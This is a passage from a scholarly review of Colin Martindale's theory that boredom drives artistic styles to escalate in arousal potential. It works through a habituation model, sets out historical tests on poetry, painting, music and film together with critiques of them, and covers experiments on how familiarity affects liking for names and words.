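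The formalists admitted that their theory could not predict the speed or direction of change, and they looked to society to explain the direction. Martindale claimed to derive both from psychology. He started from much the same observation about boredom as Göller and Shklovsky, so his claim depends on what he added to it.

### A model of habituation

A small model can show what follows from habituation alone and what needs a further assumption. Let x be the arousal potential of a new work and h the audience's habituation, both in the invented units of the curve that illustrated Berlyne's theory earlier. The audience feels only the difference, x − h. Liking on that curve peaks when this difference is 4.7, so an artist who wants to please the audience as much as possible makes x = 4.7 + h.

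After each work, the audience loses a fraction d of its old habituation and gains an amount k for every unit of arousal potential in the work:

h next = (1 − d)h + k·x

The table gives the arousal potential of each successive work for three values of k. The audience starts with no habituation and, between works, loses 30 per cent of what it has built up (d = 0.3).

| k | Work 1 | Work 2 | Work 3 | Work 4 | Work 5 | Long run |
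|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.70 | 5.17 | 5.55 | 5.85 | 6.09 | levels off at 7.05 |
| 0.3 | 4.70 | 6.11 | 7.52 | 8.93 | 10.34 | rises by 1.41 each time, without limit |
| 0.4 | 4.70 | 6.58 | 8.65 | 10.92 | 13.43 | rises ever faster |

In every row, the audience habituates and each artist responds by making more stimulating work. But when k is 0.1, the escalation levels off. When x reaches 7.05, habituation is 2.35. The audience then loses 0.3 × 2.35 = 0.705 units of habituation between works and gains the same amount, 0.1 × 7.05, so the next artist has no reason to go further. In general, x levels off at 4.7 × d/(d − k) whenever k is smaller than d.

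Habituation therefore leads to endless escalation only if audiences tire at least as fast as they recover. Experiments in which people get bored with a repeated picture don't establish whether this condition holds, and the 1986 argument doesn't account for recovery.

The model also favours Martindale by assuming that habituation to one work carries over fully to the next. If people tire of particular styles rather than of stimulation in general, an artist can please them by reviving a style they have forgotten. Suppose the artists in the middle row of the table abandon their style after the fourth work, when habituation to it is 5.64. If the audience sees nothing in that style for the next ten rounds, habituation falls to 0.16, and a revival needs an arousal potential of only 4.86, almost the same as the first work. Shklovsky described this kind of history, in which styles constantly change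 and audiences constantly get bored, but arousal potential does not rise in the long run.

### Generations, tombs and miniskirts

Critics of Göller, among them Wundt in 1904, had objected that boredom belongs to individuals, so when one generation tires of a style, the next should come to it fresh. Martindale answered that audiences change gradually rather than in separate generations. The readers of French poetry on 2 January 1650 were almost exactly the readers of 1 January, apart from a few deaths and newcomers. The newcomers were too few to change the prevailing taste and had to adapt to it, and the same has been true every day since.

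This is true from one day to the next, but small daily changes add up. If 3 per cent of an audience leaves each year and people with no habituation take their places, only 54 per cent of the original members remain after twenty years, so average habituation falls by 46 per cent even if nobody recovers from boredom. In the model, this replacement increases d, which makes escalation more likely to level off.

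Newcomers can gain some of the habituation they missed by studying older works at school or in museums. A newcomer who starts with the fourth work in the middle row without this training feels its full 8.93 units. On the invented curve, this gives the work a hedonic value of about −0.4, well into displeasure. The transfer of boredom therefore works best for a small public that knows the tradition, such as poets who write largely for one another.

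Martindale used the same idea to explain why arts change at different speeds. Creative people prefer more novel and complex things than others do, and artists see more art than anyone else. An art should therefore change faster when its makers ignore the public and work for their colleagues. It should also change faster the more often people see it. Living-room furniture, for example, should change faster than bedroom furniture, and everyday clothes faster than formal dress. Göller had similarly predicted that styles change faster when people put up more buildings.

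Other predictions follow from Berlyne's idea that arousal from different sources adds up. Nudes already arouse viewers, and sacred pictures arouse believers, so painters of either have less room for novelty than painters of still lifes. Large public buildings should change more slowly than private houses, because their size is already impressive. A researcher could test these predictions by comparing how quickly the different kinds of work change.

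The theory's predictions about society are less precise. A war or revolution raises people's arousal for a time, which should make them want calmer art and so slow the rise in art's arousal potential. City life and rapid social change also raise arousal, but Martindale thought that people adapt to such lasting conditions and then need more stimulation to feel pleasure, so art should change faster. The theory does not specify how long a disturbance must last before its effect reverses. A historian could therefore use the theory to explain either faster or slower change during a thirty-year war.

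Ancient Egyptian art seems a clear counterexample because it kept much the same forms for a very long time, and Berlyne raised it as an objection. Martindale replied that the Egyptians sealed much of their painting in tombs, where nobody could grow tired of it. This fits his claim about exposure, but the painters saw their own work, and he counted artists among the most influential members of an audience. Later, however, he listed Egyptian painting among the arts in which he had measured a rise, and said it was a mistake to think it had not evolved. Slow evolution would fit both replies, but the tombs would then have to explain only why it was slow.

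Women's fashion poses the opposite difficulty because upper-class women's clothes have become much simpler over several hundred years. Martindale argued that observers respond to the clothes and the wearer together, and that simpler clothes more than make up for the lost ornament by revealing more of the body. As evidence, he said that men who vividly remember miniskirts seldom remember the fabric. He added that modern women own more clothes, so variety makes up for plainness.

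Berlyne's theory allows one source of arousal to replace another, so the reply is legitimate. But Martindale did not measure total arousal, so if a critic finds that ornament has declined, a defender can nearly always name something else that may have increased. The explanation also fails for men, whose clothes became plainer over the same centuries even though a dark suit reveals no more of its wearer than an embroidered coat.

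Martindale accepted that arousal potential does sometimes fall. It may fall during long periods of social chaos, under rulers who suppress art they dislike, as the Nazis did, or in a small society that produces too few gifted artists. His predictions hold only while society's usual level of arousal and the artists' independence from the public stay roughly constant. These conditions are reasonable, but they weaken the theory unless researchers check them before looking at the trend, because one of them probably changed in any century when an art became simpler.

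### Dreamlike thinking and looser rules

The second half of the theory concerns how artists find something new to make. In *The laws governing the history of poetry*, Martindale argued that once we know how people produce new ideas, we can predict both that poetry will change and in what direction.

Martindale took his account of creativity from Ernst Kris, a psychoanalyst who in 1952 divided creative work into two stages. In the first, inspiration, the artist's thinking drifts towards what psychoanalysts call primary process, the associative and illogical thinking of dreams and daydreams. Kris called this movement regression. In the second, elaboration, the artist returns to logical, realistic thinking, or secondary process, and works the material into a form that obeys the rules of the style. Martindale used these terms only as labels for kinds of thinking and did not rely on the rest of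 psychoanalysis.

An artist can then become more original through deeper regression or less elaboration. Deeper regression brings together less closely related ideas, producing a stranger metaphor in a well-formed sentence. Less elaboration leaves the material rougher, as in Martindale's example "chairs the fooding table", which uses ordinary associations but breaks the rules of grammar. Because breaking rules is the more drastic step, he expected artists to try deeper regression first. As a style ages, its content should therefore become more dreamlike and bizarre while its rules stay much the same.

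The 1973 simulation asked people to complete phrases such as "a pencil is like". Some of their answers, all grammatical similes, appear in *The Muse and the Clockwork in the Clockwork Muse*, a lecture by the psychologist Dean Simonton. One person called a pencil a yellow cigarette that spreads its cancer on paper, which starts from a visible resemblance. Others called it the neck of an hourglass or the scratchy fingers of an insomniac, comparisons that take the reader longer to work out. According to Martindale's theory, poets working in one style search for increasingly remote comparisons as their predecessors use up the nearer ones.

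Eventually the search takes too much effort for what it yields, and artists change the style. They may take up new subjects, about which even obvious remarks are new. Martindale noted drily that when Wordsworth brought a leech gatherer into poetry, he didn't have to say anything interesting about him. Or they may loosen the rules, as French poets did around 1900 when they dropped the nineteenth-century requirement that a simile join things that are alike in some way. Paul Éluard could then write that the earth is blue like an orange. The line is startling, but "orange" comes easily to mind after "blue", so it took little regression to find.

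Primary process content, Martindale's measure of dreamlike material in a work, should therefore fall when a new style arrives and rise again as artists exhaust its easy combinations. Arousal potential should keep rising throughout. Kozbelt (2021) summarizes the theory sympathetically in *The Aesthetic Legacy of Evolution*, using the later name "primordial cognition" for dreamlike thinking. Kozbelt adds that this kind of thinking and stylistic change both increase in the long run but alternate, since an artist needs only one of them to go further.

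To measure this content in texts, Martindale built a dictionary of 3,647 words in 43 categories, some indicating primary process and others secondary process. A computer counts how often words from each category occur. The final score is the standardized sum of five groups of primary process categories, including drives, sensations and "regressive cognition", minus the secondary process score. For paintings, he relied on ratings. In a 1985 experiment, he and two colleagues asked one group of people to rate paintings and another to write stories about them. The second group used more primary process words in stories about paintings that the first group found unnatural or unlike photographs.

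Several checks suggest that the dictionary measures looser thinking. Scores were higher in texts that a person wrote on psilocybin than in texts from before or after, in stories by people who had taken marijuana than in stories by people given a placebo, and in younger children's stories than in older children's. But a high score doesn't prove that a poet was in a dreamlike state, because poets can learn dream imagery from other poets and use it deliberately. A fashion for such imagery could produce the same rise and fall without anyone regressing more deeply.

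### Why styles end

Martindale considered three explanations for why artists abandon a style, each with its own prediction about the style's last years.

| Explanation | Why artists change style | Arousal potential late in the style | Primary process content late in the style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least effort | The old style still works but takes more effort than a new one | Keeps rising | Keeps rising |
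| Exhaustion | No usable new combinations remain | Falls, or rises too slowly | Levels off |
| Evolutionary trap | Deeper regression begins to reduce originality | Levels off or falls | Keeps rising |

The least-effort explanation depends on artists knowing that an old style demands too much effort, and they may not know this. They would have to try the style to find out, but the founders of new styles are not usually artists who abandoned the old one. The exhaustion explanation avoids this problem because young artists and their public can see that late works in the old style are failing.

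In the evolutionary trap, artists fail because they keep using a method that once worked. Moderate regression frees associations, but very deep regression also simplifies thought, leaving fewer ideas to combine. Poets who respond to a bored public by regressing further then produce less varied work, which bores the public more. Martindale favoured this explanation after studying the English metaphysical poets of the seventeenth century.

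The choice affects the main theory because, under either exhaustion or the trap, arousal potential stalls or even falls towards the end of each style. The long-term rise would then be uneven, and a researcher who measured only the last decades of a style might find no escalation.

### The end of art

In *The Evolution and End of Art as Hegelian Tragedy*, an essay published in Russian in 2007 and in English in 2009, Martindale argued that escalation eventually destroys an art. The philosopher Hegel had described tragedy as a collision between two principles that are both right. In Sophocles' *Antigone*, the heroine has a duty to bury her brother, and the king has a duty to enforce the law against it. Martindale thought the high arts face a similar conflict, because a work must both communicate something and be new. As artists pursue novelty, their work becomes more unpredictable, until nobody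 can understand it. They can't restore its meaning by going back to earlier styles, because repetition doesn't count as art.

Martindale concluded that poetry was close to extinction and that classical music, sculpture and painting were already dead, with painting having died in the 1960s. Modern painting was his main example of an evolutionary trap. Manet gave up shading, the Impressionists gave up detail and Matisse reduced the range of colours. Each step made pictures more striking but left later painters one less thing to vary. Eventually, he thought, abstract pictures looked so alike that no further evolution was possible.

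Martindale argued that popular arts would survive because their "memory" is poor and old styles can return, as they do in clothes and furniture. He thereby conceded that a bored public need not make an art escalate continually. On this account, poetry differs from fashion because poets and their readers remember what earlier poets did and refuse to accept it again.

In the habituation model, the death of an art needs a separate explanation, because an audience that has followed the whole tradition still feels 4.7 units and enjoys the work however high x climbs. An art dies only if comprehension depends on x rather than x − h. If people can't understand anything above 10 units, the artists in the middle row of the table exceed that limit with their fifth work, at 10.34. Those in the top row never rise above 7.05, so they can go on indefinitely.

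Martindale also noted that English poets were adding and dropping words ever faster, and calculated that if the trend continued, within this century they would have to replace more than their entire vocabulary every twenty years. That is impossible, so the trend has to slow. This could happen because poetry dies out, but also because poets settle on a more stable vocabulary.

The need to communicate also weakens Martindale's earlier case. In 1986 he argued that only the pressure for novelty was constant enough to produce a trend, but by 2007 he counted communication as a second constant pressure. Because the two pull in opposite directions, an art might reach a balance at which a little more novelty would reduce understanding too much. Martindale excluded that outcome by definition, because in the essay a work stops being art if unpredictability stops rising. He acknowledged that his definition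 of high art implied both how it must evolve and how it must die.

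## Whether the arts have escalated: historical evidence, 1975 to 2026

Martindale eventually defined high art in a way that required it to escalate, but his earlier theory could have turned out false. If it is right, the arousal potential of poems, paintings and melodies should rise from one generation to the next. Martindale published a first test, on French poetry, in 1975 and later tested British poetry, Italian painting, Japanese prints, classical music and short stories. Researchers have since used digital libraries to track similar quantities across many thousands of works, usually for purposes other than testing his theory.

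### Martindale's main tests

For British poetry, Martindale divided the years from 1490 to 1949 into 23 twenty-year periods. He chose the most eminent poets born in each, judging by the number of pages they fill in the Oxford anthologies. He took two poets from each of the first two periods and five from each of the others, 109 in all. He then sampled the first eight lines of verse on 50 random pages of each poet's works, about 3,000 words per poet.

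A computer calculated seven measures for each poet and corrected them for sample length. Martindale added them with equal weight and called the total the Composite Variability Index.

| Measure | What Martindale took it to show |
|---|---|
| Polarity of the words | How striking their meanings are |
| Number of word associates | Ambiguity, from words with several meanings |
| Percentage of words that occur only once | Complexity or difficulty |
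| Average word length | Complexity or difficulty |
| Variation in word frequency | Variability |
| Variation in word length | Variability |
| Variation in phrase length | Variability |

The index rose in an almost straight line over the 460 years. Martindale tested this with the F statistic, which compares the variation a pattern explains with the variation it leaves unexplained. F is close to 1 when the pattern explains no more than chance would. It was 178.32 for the straight line, with 1 and 86 degrees of freedom, and only 1.11 for all the bends around the line combined.

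The index kept rising through the neoclassical periods, even though the neoclassical poets called for order and simplicity. The polarity of words and the variation in phrase length fell, but longer and rarer words more than made up for it. The index did not rise any faster among recent poets, which counts slightly against Martindale's view that an art should change faster as its makers grow more independent of the public. He suggested that poets' independence may not have changed as much as people think.

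To check whether the English language had changed in the same way as its poetry, Martindale analysed ten samples from every twentieth volume of the *Annual Register*, a yearly chronicle of world events, between 1770 and 1970. The index showed no trend, and the volumes differed no more than expected by chance (F(10, 99) = 0.76). This is a useful control, but it covers only one publication and 200 of the 460 years. English changed a great deal between the Tudors and 1770, and we can't tell from the *Register* how much of the earlier rise came from the language.

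Berlyne had thought that the pressure for novelty in art was recent. Martindale therefore looked for it in Italian painters born between 1330 and 1729, taking four from each of 20 periods and one painting by each. Each painting had to include a human figure but could not be a portrait. Fifty-one people without artistic training rated slides of the 80 paintings on 24 scales. Ratings of how active, tense, disordered and complex the paintings were tended to correlate, and Martindale combined them into a score for arousal potential. This score rose over time, but weakly (F(1, 60) = 4.88, where 4.00 is enough for statistical significance).

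For music, Martindale and Uemura chose three composers from each of 21 periods in each of four countries, Britain, France, Germany and Italy. The composers were born between 1490 and 1909. A violinist recorded one theme of three to six bars by each composer, 252 in all. Listeners rated the themes, and a computer calculated how unusual the note-to-note steps were in the first ten notes of each. The combined score rose overall (F(1, 168) = 49.60), and the trend was significantly curved. The score rose steadily in Britain and Germany and almost steadily in France, but in Italy it rose and then fell. Martindale attributed the Italian pattern to the many later composers there who wrote operas for a large public and so had less freedom to please each other.

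These F values are hard to compare because the samples differ in size. Dividing F by the sum of F and the second number in its brackets gives the share of the variation that a straight line explains, after setting aside other differences between groups. That share is 67 per cent for poetry, 23 per cent for music and 8 per cent for painting. The trend is therefore strongest in poetry, where a computer counted words, and weakest in painting, where people judged the works by eye.

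### From word counts to arousal

The index measures variety and difficulty, which are not the same as arousal. Martindale chose the seven measures because they looked reasonable, without showing that readers find high-scoring poems more arousing. Long words can make a text harder to read without making it more arousing, as in a list of chemicals. Repetition lowers the percentage of words that occur only once, but it can affect an audience strongly, as when King Lear says "never" five times in a row over his dead daughter.

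None of the seven measures compares a poem with earlier poems, although Martindale expected artists to escalate mainly through novelty. A poet who copied the previous generation's difficult style would get the same score as that generation. The measures are also weighted equally, and in the neoclassical periods some fell while others rose, so a different weighting might have shown a pause instead of a steady rise.

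Ratings come closer to measuring arousal, and modern raters have one advantage. In the habituation model described earlier, each audience feels the same stimulation from the art of its own time because its habituation keeps pace with the art, so only someone outside the sequence would notice the rise. But modern raters can't tell how novel an altarpiece was in 1400. Because they grew up with photographs, they may also find a medieval Madonna unnatural even if its first viewers did not, and "unnatural" was one of the scales that Martindale used to measure primary process content.

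The measure of musical originality has a similar flaw. Martindale counted a step between two notes as unusual if it was rare among all 252 themes. The score of a theme from 1600 therefore depended partly on music from 1900, which the theme's first listeners could not have heard.

### Cycles made from random numbers

The theory also predicts that primary process content, the dreamlike material in a work, falls when a new style arrives and rises as the style ages. Martindale reported such cycles in all three arts. In British poetry, primary process content rose over the long term, with cycles of about four periods, or 80 years, around that trend. The falls coincided with styles such as the Jacobean, the Neoclassic and the Romantic. In Italian painting, the cycles lasted about 120 years.

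The statistician Cosma Shalizi attacked this part of the work in a blog post, *In which Dunning-Krueger meets Slutsky-Yule, and they make music together* (2010). He took one example from *The Clockwork Muse*, in which Martindale traced the primary process content of Beethoven's music from 1795 to 1826. Martindale had smoothed the scores with a two-year moving average and fitted this equation, where PC(t) is the content in year t:

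PC(t) = −1.59 + 0.23t − 0.01t² + 0.58 PC(t−1) − 0.55 PC(t−2)

The terms with t and t² describe one slow rise and fall. The last two terms make each year's score depend on the scores of the previous two years, which produces shorter waves. The equation explained 50 per cent of the variation, and Martindale matched the peaks and troughs to what critics say about Beethoven's development.

Shalizi replaced the Beethoven data with random numbers, one for each year, and treated them in the same way. In one run the equation explained 45 per cent of the variation in the random numbers, and its last two coefficients were 0.63 and −0.51. Over 1,000 further runs, the median variation explained was 43 per cent, and in 28 per cent of the runs the equation fitted the random numbers better than Martindale's had fitted the Beethoven data.

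The smoothing causes this, as a small example shows. The first sixteen digits of pi jump about with no pattern:

3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, 3, 5, 8, 9, 7, 9, 3

Averaging each digit with the next gives

2, 2.5, 2.5, 3, 7, 5.5, 4, 5.5, 4, 4, 6.5, 8.5, 8, 8, 6

The averages start low, climb to 7, sink to 4, climb to 8.5 and begin to fall. A historian who saw them on a graph might look for two styles to explain the two peaks. The waves appear because neighbouring averages share a digit, so the first 9, for instance, raises both the fifth and sixth averages. Statisticians call this the Yule–Slutsky effect.

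Martindale knew that smoothing could produce misleading results, but thought he had ruled that out. He wrote that smoothing creates positive correlations that shrink as the years get further apart, whereas his equation had a positive coefficient followed by a negative one. Shalizi replied that Martindale had confused the correlation between scores some years apart with the coefficients of an equation that uses several past years at once.

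The difference can be worked out for pure noise. After a two-year average, scores one year apart have a correlation of 0.5, and scores two years apart have none. The best equation for predicting a score from the previous two then has the coefficients

0.5 / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.67 and −0.5² / (1 − 0.5²) = −0.33

The second coefficient is negative because last year's average combines last year's number, which helps the prediction, with the number from the year before, which doesn't. Subtracting part of the average from two years ago removes some of that unhelpful number. An equation with these coefficients describes waves six to seven years long, even though the underlying numbers have none. Smoothing random noise produces the same alternating signs that reassured Martindale.

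Shalizi reran only this analysis, but considered it typical of the book. His criticism removes the evidence for cycles wherever Martindale used moving averages. It doesn't apply directly to the cycles in British poetry, because there Martindale averaged each twenty-year period separately, so no poet counted in two neighbouring averages. The evidence for those cycles is weak for other reasons. The equation for poetry explains 27 per cent of the variation in 23 points. It uses the score from two periods earlier, while the equation for painting uses the scores from one and three periods earlier, and the equation for French music uses the previous five. An equation with five past scores would explain about a third of the variation in 21 random numbers. If each art needs a different equation, chosen after looking at the data, a good fit is little evidence of a cycle.

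Averaging neighbouring periods cannot turn noise into an upward trend that lasts 460 years, but random drift could produce one. Suppose each generation of poets inherits the previous generation's style and changes it slightly in a random direction. After 23 generations the style will often have moved a long way without any pressure to escalate, and a straight line will typically account for a little under half of the variation over that time. In Martindale's data on poetry, a straight line accounts for 88 per cent of the differences between periods, and the rest is no larger than differences between individual poets would produce. Random drift rarely produces so straight a trend, so something in British poetry did increase steadily, though the index may not show that it was arousal potential.

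### Traditions that valued copying

Shalizi accepted that a demand for novelty within a fixed style might sometimes drive an art in the way Martindale described. He quoted the historian of Islam Marshall Hodgson on an example from Arabic poetry. From the late ninth century, critics in Baghdad held poets to the forms of the old desert ode but still expected something new. The poets responded with more far-fetched similes and more obscure learning. In Hodgson's view, al-Mutanabbi, who died in 965, took this as far as it could go without absurdity, and his successors often went further.

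Shalizi objected to treating this as a universal law, and quoted another historian, Joseph Levenson, on China. Levenson argued that by the middle of the Qing dynasty, Chinese painting had exhausted its possibilities by any internal standard. Yet painters carried on for generations with no fear of imitation. In 1692 Wang Hui willingly wrote on a landscape that it was a copy of a copy of a Song dynasty original. A compiler praised another painter, Yun Shouping, for returning to an eleventh-century way of painting flowers and making his work one with it.

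Levenson concluded that an art form is exhausted when its practitioners think it is. He also asked why, if exhaustion came from inside the art, some publics took so much longer than others to abandon a worn-out form. These painters are harder for Martindale to explain than the Egyptian tombs, because connoisseurs saw and discussed the pictures. Martindale could reply that faithful copyists are not artists in his sense, but his theory would then cover only cultures that already prize originality. Habituation may be common to all nervous systems, but what a culture teaches seems to determine whether a bored viewer demands something new or learns to enjoy fine differences between copies.

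### Poems and novels in digital libraries

Modern ratings of individual words allow a more direct test on poetry. Kao and Jurafsky (2015), in *A computational analysis of poetic style*, compared 88 poems by American poets born in the nineteenth century with 100 by prize-winning and other well-regarded American poets born in the twentieth. They also analysed 71 poems by the Imagists, a small group around Ezra Pound who from 1912 to 1917 campaigned to replace sentiment with hard, clear images. They estimated arousal using a list of nearly 14,000 words that people had rated for it, on which "panicky" scores high and "sad" low.

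The average arousal of the words fell from 4.09 in the older poems to 3.98 in the contemporary ones, and it kept falling after 1912. Average word length, one of Martindale's seven measures, barely changed (4.10 letters against 4.16), as did the variety of the vocabulary. But a poem can arouse readers with low-arousal words. Pound's two-line poem compares faces in a Métro station to petals on a wet branch, and its force comes from the comparison. One source of arousal therefore declined, but whether total arousal did is unknown.

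Kao and Jurafsky also tested the idea, which they attribute to Martindale, that the pressure for novelty gradually makes poetry more concrete. Later poems did use more concrete words, but whether a poem came before or after 1912 explained the difference, and its exact year added nothing. There was no significant trend within either period. This pattern suggests that a movement changed the standard, because constant pressure from boredom should have produced a gradual trend.

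Underwood and Sellers (2016) used a much larger sample in *The Longue Durée of Literary Prestige* and did find a trend over time. They collected 360 volumes of poetry that prominent magazines had reviewed between 1820 and 1919, and 360 drawn at random from a digital library, most of them obscure. They trained a statistical model to distinguish the two groups by the frequencies of 3,200 common words, and always tested it on authors excluded from its training data. The model classified 79 per cent of the volumes correctly, compared with 64 per cent for literary scholars who saw single pages.

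The standards behind this prestige changed little over the century. A model trained on a single quarter of it classified about 77 per cent of all the volumes correctly. Reviewed poets used concrete, rather desolate words, such as "hollow", "blind" and "bitter", while "love", "sweet" and "homes" were typical of obscure books. The words typical of reviewed books also became more common in all books over time, so a poet had to be ever darker and more concrete to stand out. The same shift appeared within each half and each quarter of the century.

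This is the best modern evidence for the gradual exaggeration that Martindale expected from peak shift. Underwood and Sellers suggest that poets may have imitated prominent examples and slightly exaggerated the features that made them prominent. They also offer the reverse explanation, that language may have been changing for other reasons and readers may have formed their taste by contrasting the latest work with an embarrassing past. Either way, the direction of change depended on what distinguished admired poets at the time, which did not have to be greater complexity. Underwood and Sellers don't expect the trend to continue for ever.

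The two studies disagree about whether poetry became concrete gradually or suddenly. For the nineteenth century, the 720 volumes deserve more weight than a few dozen poems, and Underwood and Sellers regard the modernists' concrete images as the continuation of a long trend. But their data end in 1919, so they can't show how much more concrete later poetry became because of the Imagists.

Emotion words have also become less common in English-language fiction. Morin and Acerbi (2016), in *Birth of the cool*, counted words for positive and negative emotions in more than 300,000 volumes from 1900 to 2000, and in two smaller collections that go back to about 1700. In the smaller collections, emotion words made up about 4 per cent of the text, and their share fell by about 0.7 percentage points per century. Nearly all of the decline was in positive words.

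The decline in emotional language remained after Morin and Acerbi controlled for the writers' age, sex and vocabulary size. Generational replacement cannot fully explain it either, since nine of the eleven writers with the longest careers used less emotional language as they went on. Morin and Acerbi tentatively suggest that Romantic writers happened to be unusually emotional and that later writers drifted back towards the average, which would be change without escalation.

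Both the counts of emotion words and Kao and Jurafsky's arousal scores depend on what words mean to people now. "Fond" once had mainly negative connotations, and "fine" and "gentle" have lost much of their force. Morin and Acerbi doubt that such shifts explain the decline, because positive words as a group would have had to weaken. Martindale had also found a decline in emotional words among French and American poets. He could accept it because he expected novelty and complexity to account for most of the escalation, but a reader of 1800 who wanted strong feelings would not have found literature escalating.

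### Films

Sreenivasan (2013), in *Quantitative analysis of the evolution of novelty in cinema through crowdsourced keywords*, measured novelty directly by comparing each film with all earlier ones. Users of the Internet Movie Database tag films with keywords for their plots, settings and style, such as "held-at-gunpoint" or "coffee-shop". Sreenivasan gave each keyword a score for surprise:

−log P / log(N + 1)

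Here N is the number of earlier films, and P is the share of all films so far, including the new one, that have the keyword. A keyword that has never appeared scores 1. One that appears in 1 per cent of 10,000 films scores 0.5. A film's novelty is the average score of its keywords.

The typical novelty of American films fell slightly from 1929 to 1945, while the big studios could sell cinemas almost anything they made. It rose in the 1960s, as the studio system broke up and television competed for audiences. The novelty of action films rose sharply at about the time of the first James Bond films. Otherwise, typical novelty changed little through 1998, and the most common score was always between 0.53 and 0.63. A second score, based on unusual pairs of keywords, showed a similar pattern.

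This stability is weaker evidence against escalation than it seems. The score measures how surprising a film is to someone who knows everything made before it. In the habituation model, that is close to the stimulation an audience feels, which stays constant even while the works become more extreme. Novelty would also stay flat if film-makers kept changing subjects, from westerns to spies to spaceships, without making films more extreme. The keywords show that studios kept novelty within a narrow range, but not whether their films became more extreme.

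Sreenivasan thought investors might be aiming for such a range. He looked at 1,680 films with known budgets and revenues, this time measuring novelty against the previous six months' releases. Average revenue rose with novelty up to a score of about 0.8, then fell. Very few films scored higher than that, so the fall is uncertain.

Other features of films have changed in one direction. The literary scholar Oleg Sobchuk reviews these changes in a handbook chapter (in *Evolution of Modern Literature and Film*). The average shot lasted 12 to 13 seconds in early cinema and now lasts 4 to 5. Shots grew shorter during the silent era and again after sound arrived. Movement on the screen has increased, and mystery films have become less chronological, which keeps viewers curious about what they have missed. One explanation is that people attend to movement almost involuntarily, and film-makers copy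 whatever holds the audience.

The shortening of shots is among the clearest cases of escalation in any art, and it comes from a popular one. Martindale had expected intensity to reach its limits quickly, and shots can only get so short, because viewers need some time to see what they contain. Sobchuk also warns that success is partly luck. In an online experiment with songs, separate groups of listeners roughly agreed on which songs were good and bad, but the big hits differed between groups. Artists may therefore copy features that had nothing to do with a work's success.

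### Classical music

In *Predictability and Statistical Memory in Classical Sonatas and Quartets*, Chen-Plotkin, Kulkarni and Bassett (2025) analysed 605 files of piano sonatas and string quartets by Haydn, Mozart, Beethoven and Schubert. They treated the highest note at each moment as the melody and calculated how much one note helps to predict a later one. This predictive value drops as the notes get further apart. The faster it drops, the less a listener can predict from earlier notes.

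Mozart, the second oldest of the four composers, differed from the other three. In his sonatas the information faded at a rate of 0.25 per note, against 0.14 for the others together, and in the quartets the rates were 0.23 and 0.17. If unpredictability had grown steadily, Haydn, born in 1732, would have been the most predictable and Schubert, born in 1797, the least. Four composers from two generations are too few to reveal a trend, and the method leaves out harmony, rhythm and loudness, in which Beethoven surprised his audiences most. But the result shows how easily differences between individuals can hide any change from one generation to the next.

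### Elite and popular art

Martindale (2007), in *Response*, argued that the high arts develop almost independently of society, while the popular arts follow it. By then he had extended his study of poetry to 170 British poets from about 1300 onwards. When he compared the content of their poems with hundreds of social and economic statistics, he found fewer significant correlations than chance would produce. He found many such correlations for the lyrics of American popular songs.

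The digital studies only partly support this division between elite and popular art. Kao and Jurafsky also analysed 100 poems by amateurs on a public website. These rhymed more than contemporary professional poems and used more emotional and fewer concrete words. In several respects they resembled the professional poetry of the nineteenth century, which elite poets had since moved away from. But in the nineteenth century obscure poets changed in the same direction as the reviewed ones, which would be surprising if elite poets had worked in isolation. Film shots also grew steadily shorter in films made for a mass audience.

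Kozbelt called for researchers to revive Martindale's theory using large digital collections. He considered the theory unmatched in range and rigour and regretted that others had neglected it. He wanted to know how arousal potential relates to lasting fame, since Giotto is still renowned although later painters surpassed his realism. He also wanted to know whether modern and postmodern art continue the old trends or break with them. Finally, he suggested paying more attention to popular arts, where most people find their pleasure.

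Kozbelt's article repeats the claim that arousal potential always increases and does not mention Shalizi's criticism or the Italian melodies that rose and fell. Larger collections alone won't settle the matter, because the studies differ mainly in what they measure. A better test would first establish which countable features of a work raise arousal in readers, viewers and listeners. Researchers could then fix the measure in advance and apply it, without smoothing, to elite and popular works from the same years.

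## Experiments that turned against the inverted U, 1983 to 2006

Martindale's account of history starts from Berlyne's claim that people like a medium amount of arousal potential best. If the claim is false, the steady rise in Martindale's figures for British poetry needs an explanation other than the Wundt curve. From the 1970s to the 2000s, psychologists tested the claim on words, names, buildings and works of art. Many of them, including Martindale, found that liking kept rising instead of peaking in the middle.

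### Familiar names and familiar words

At the University of Leicester, Wladyslaw Sluckin, David Hargreaves and Andrew Colman studied how liking depends on familiarity. In a 1983 review, they argued for an inverted U, in which people care little for something completely unfamiliar, like it more as they get to know it, and like it less once they know it too well. Familiarity is roughly the opposite of novelty, so this is Berlyne's curve with the horizontal axis reversed.

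A study of 100 one-syllable words gave good evidence for the inverted U. The words ranged from common ones such as "chair" to rare ones such as "crore" and "nard". Some people rated how common each word was in their own experience, and others rated how much they liked it. People liked moderately familiar words best.

Colman, Hargreaves and Sluckin found a different pattern for first names in *Psychological Factors Affecting Preferences for First Names*. They took 100 male and 100 female names from a dictionary of names and asked 80 people in Leicester and 80 in Melbourne to rate them from 0 to 4, again for either familiarity or liking. Liking rose with familiarity in both countries and showed no sign of falling among the most common names. In England, Peter scored 3.70 for familiarity and 3.40 for liking, while Balthasar scored 0.25 and 0.50. But familiarity left much of the variation in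 liking unexplained. English raters found Clare and Mary about equally familiar, but gave Clare 3.30 for liking and Mary only 2.30.

Colman and his colleagues considered several reasons why names and words gave different results. Even "John" is much rarer in daily life than "chair", so the names may have covered only the rising half of the curve. Names also carry more associations than short words and may take longer to become dull.

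They suggested that people can control how often they meet some things but not others. Nobody can avoid common words or the letters of the alphabet, so these can become too familiar. But people can switch off a song, stop buying a style of coat, or choose a different name for their baby. Once a name begins to seem too common, fewer parents choose it, and it becomes less familiar until it is attractive again. Names would then seldom pass the peak, and a survey would find only the rising half of the curve.

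This idea, the preference-feedback hypothesis, would also explain why names go in and out of fashion. Of every 10,000 girls' names registered in England and Wales, 63 were Susan in 1850, 8 in 1925, 654 in 1950 and 86 in 1975. Such changes don't escalate, because parents who are tired of Susan can return to a great-grandmother's name, and nothing pushes them towards longer or stranger ones.

The timing of changes in name use does not fit the hypothesis well, however. A name stays familiar long after parents stop choosing it, because people with that name are still alive. If the hypothesis were right, raters should have disliked some familiar names that were going out of use. Yet Elizabeth, which had been declining for about 150 years, was the second best-liked female name in England, and Graham was among the five best-liked male names after thirty years of decline. Parents may like a name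 and still think it too common for their own child. Liking could also cause familiarity, since parents give their children names they like.

Colman, Best and Austin (1986), in *Familiarity and liking*, tested the hypothesis directly in two experiments. As predicted, liking rose with familiarity for things whose frequency depends on their popularity. But the predicted downturn did not appear for things people can't avoid. The missing downturn matters more than the rise, because the mere exposure effect alone would also explain a rise.

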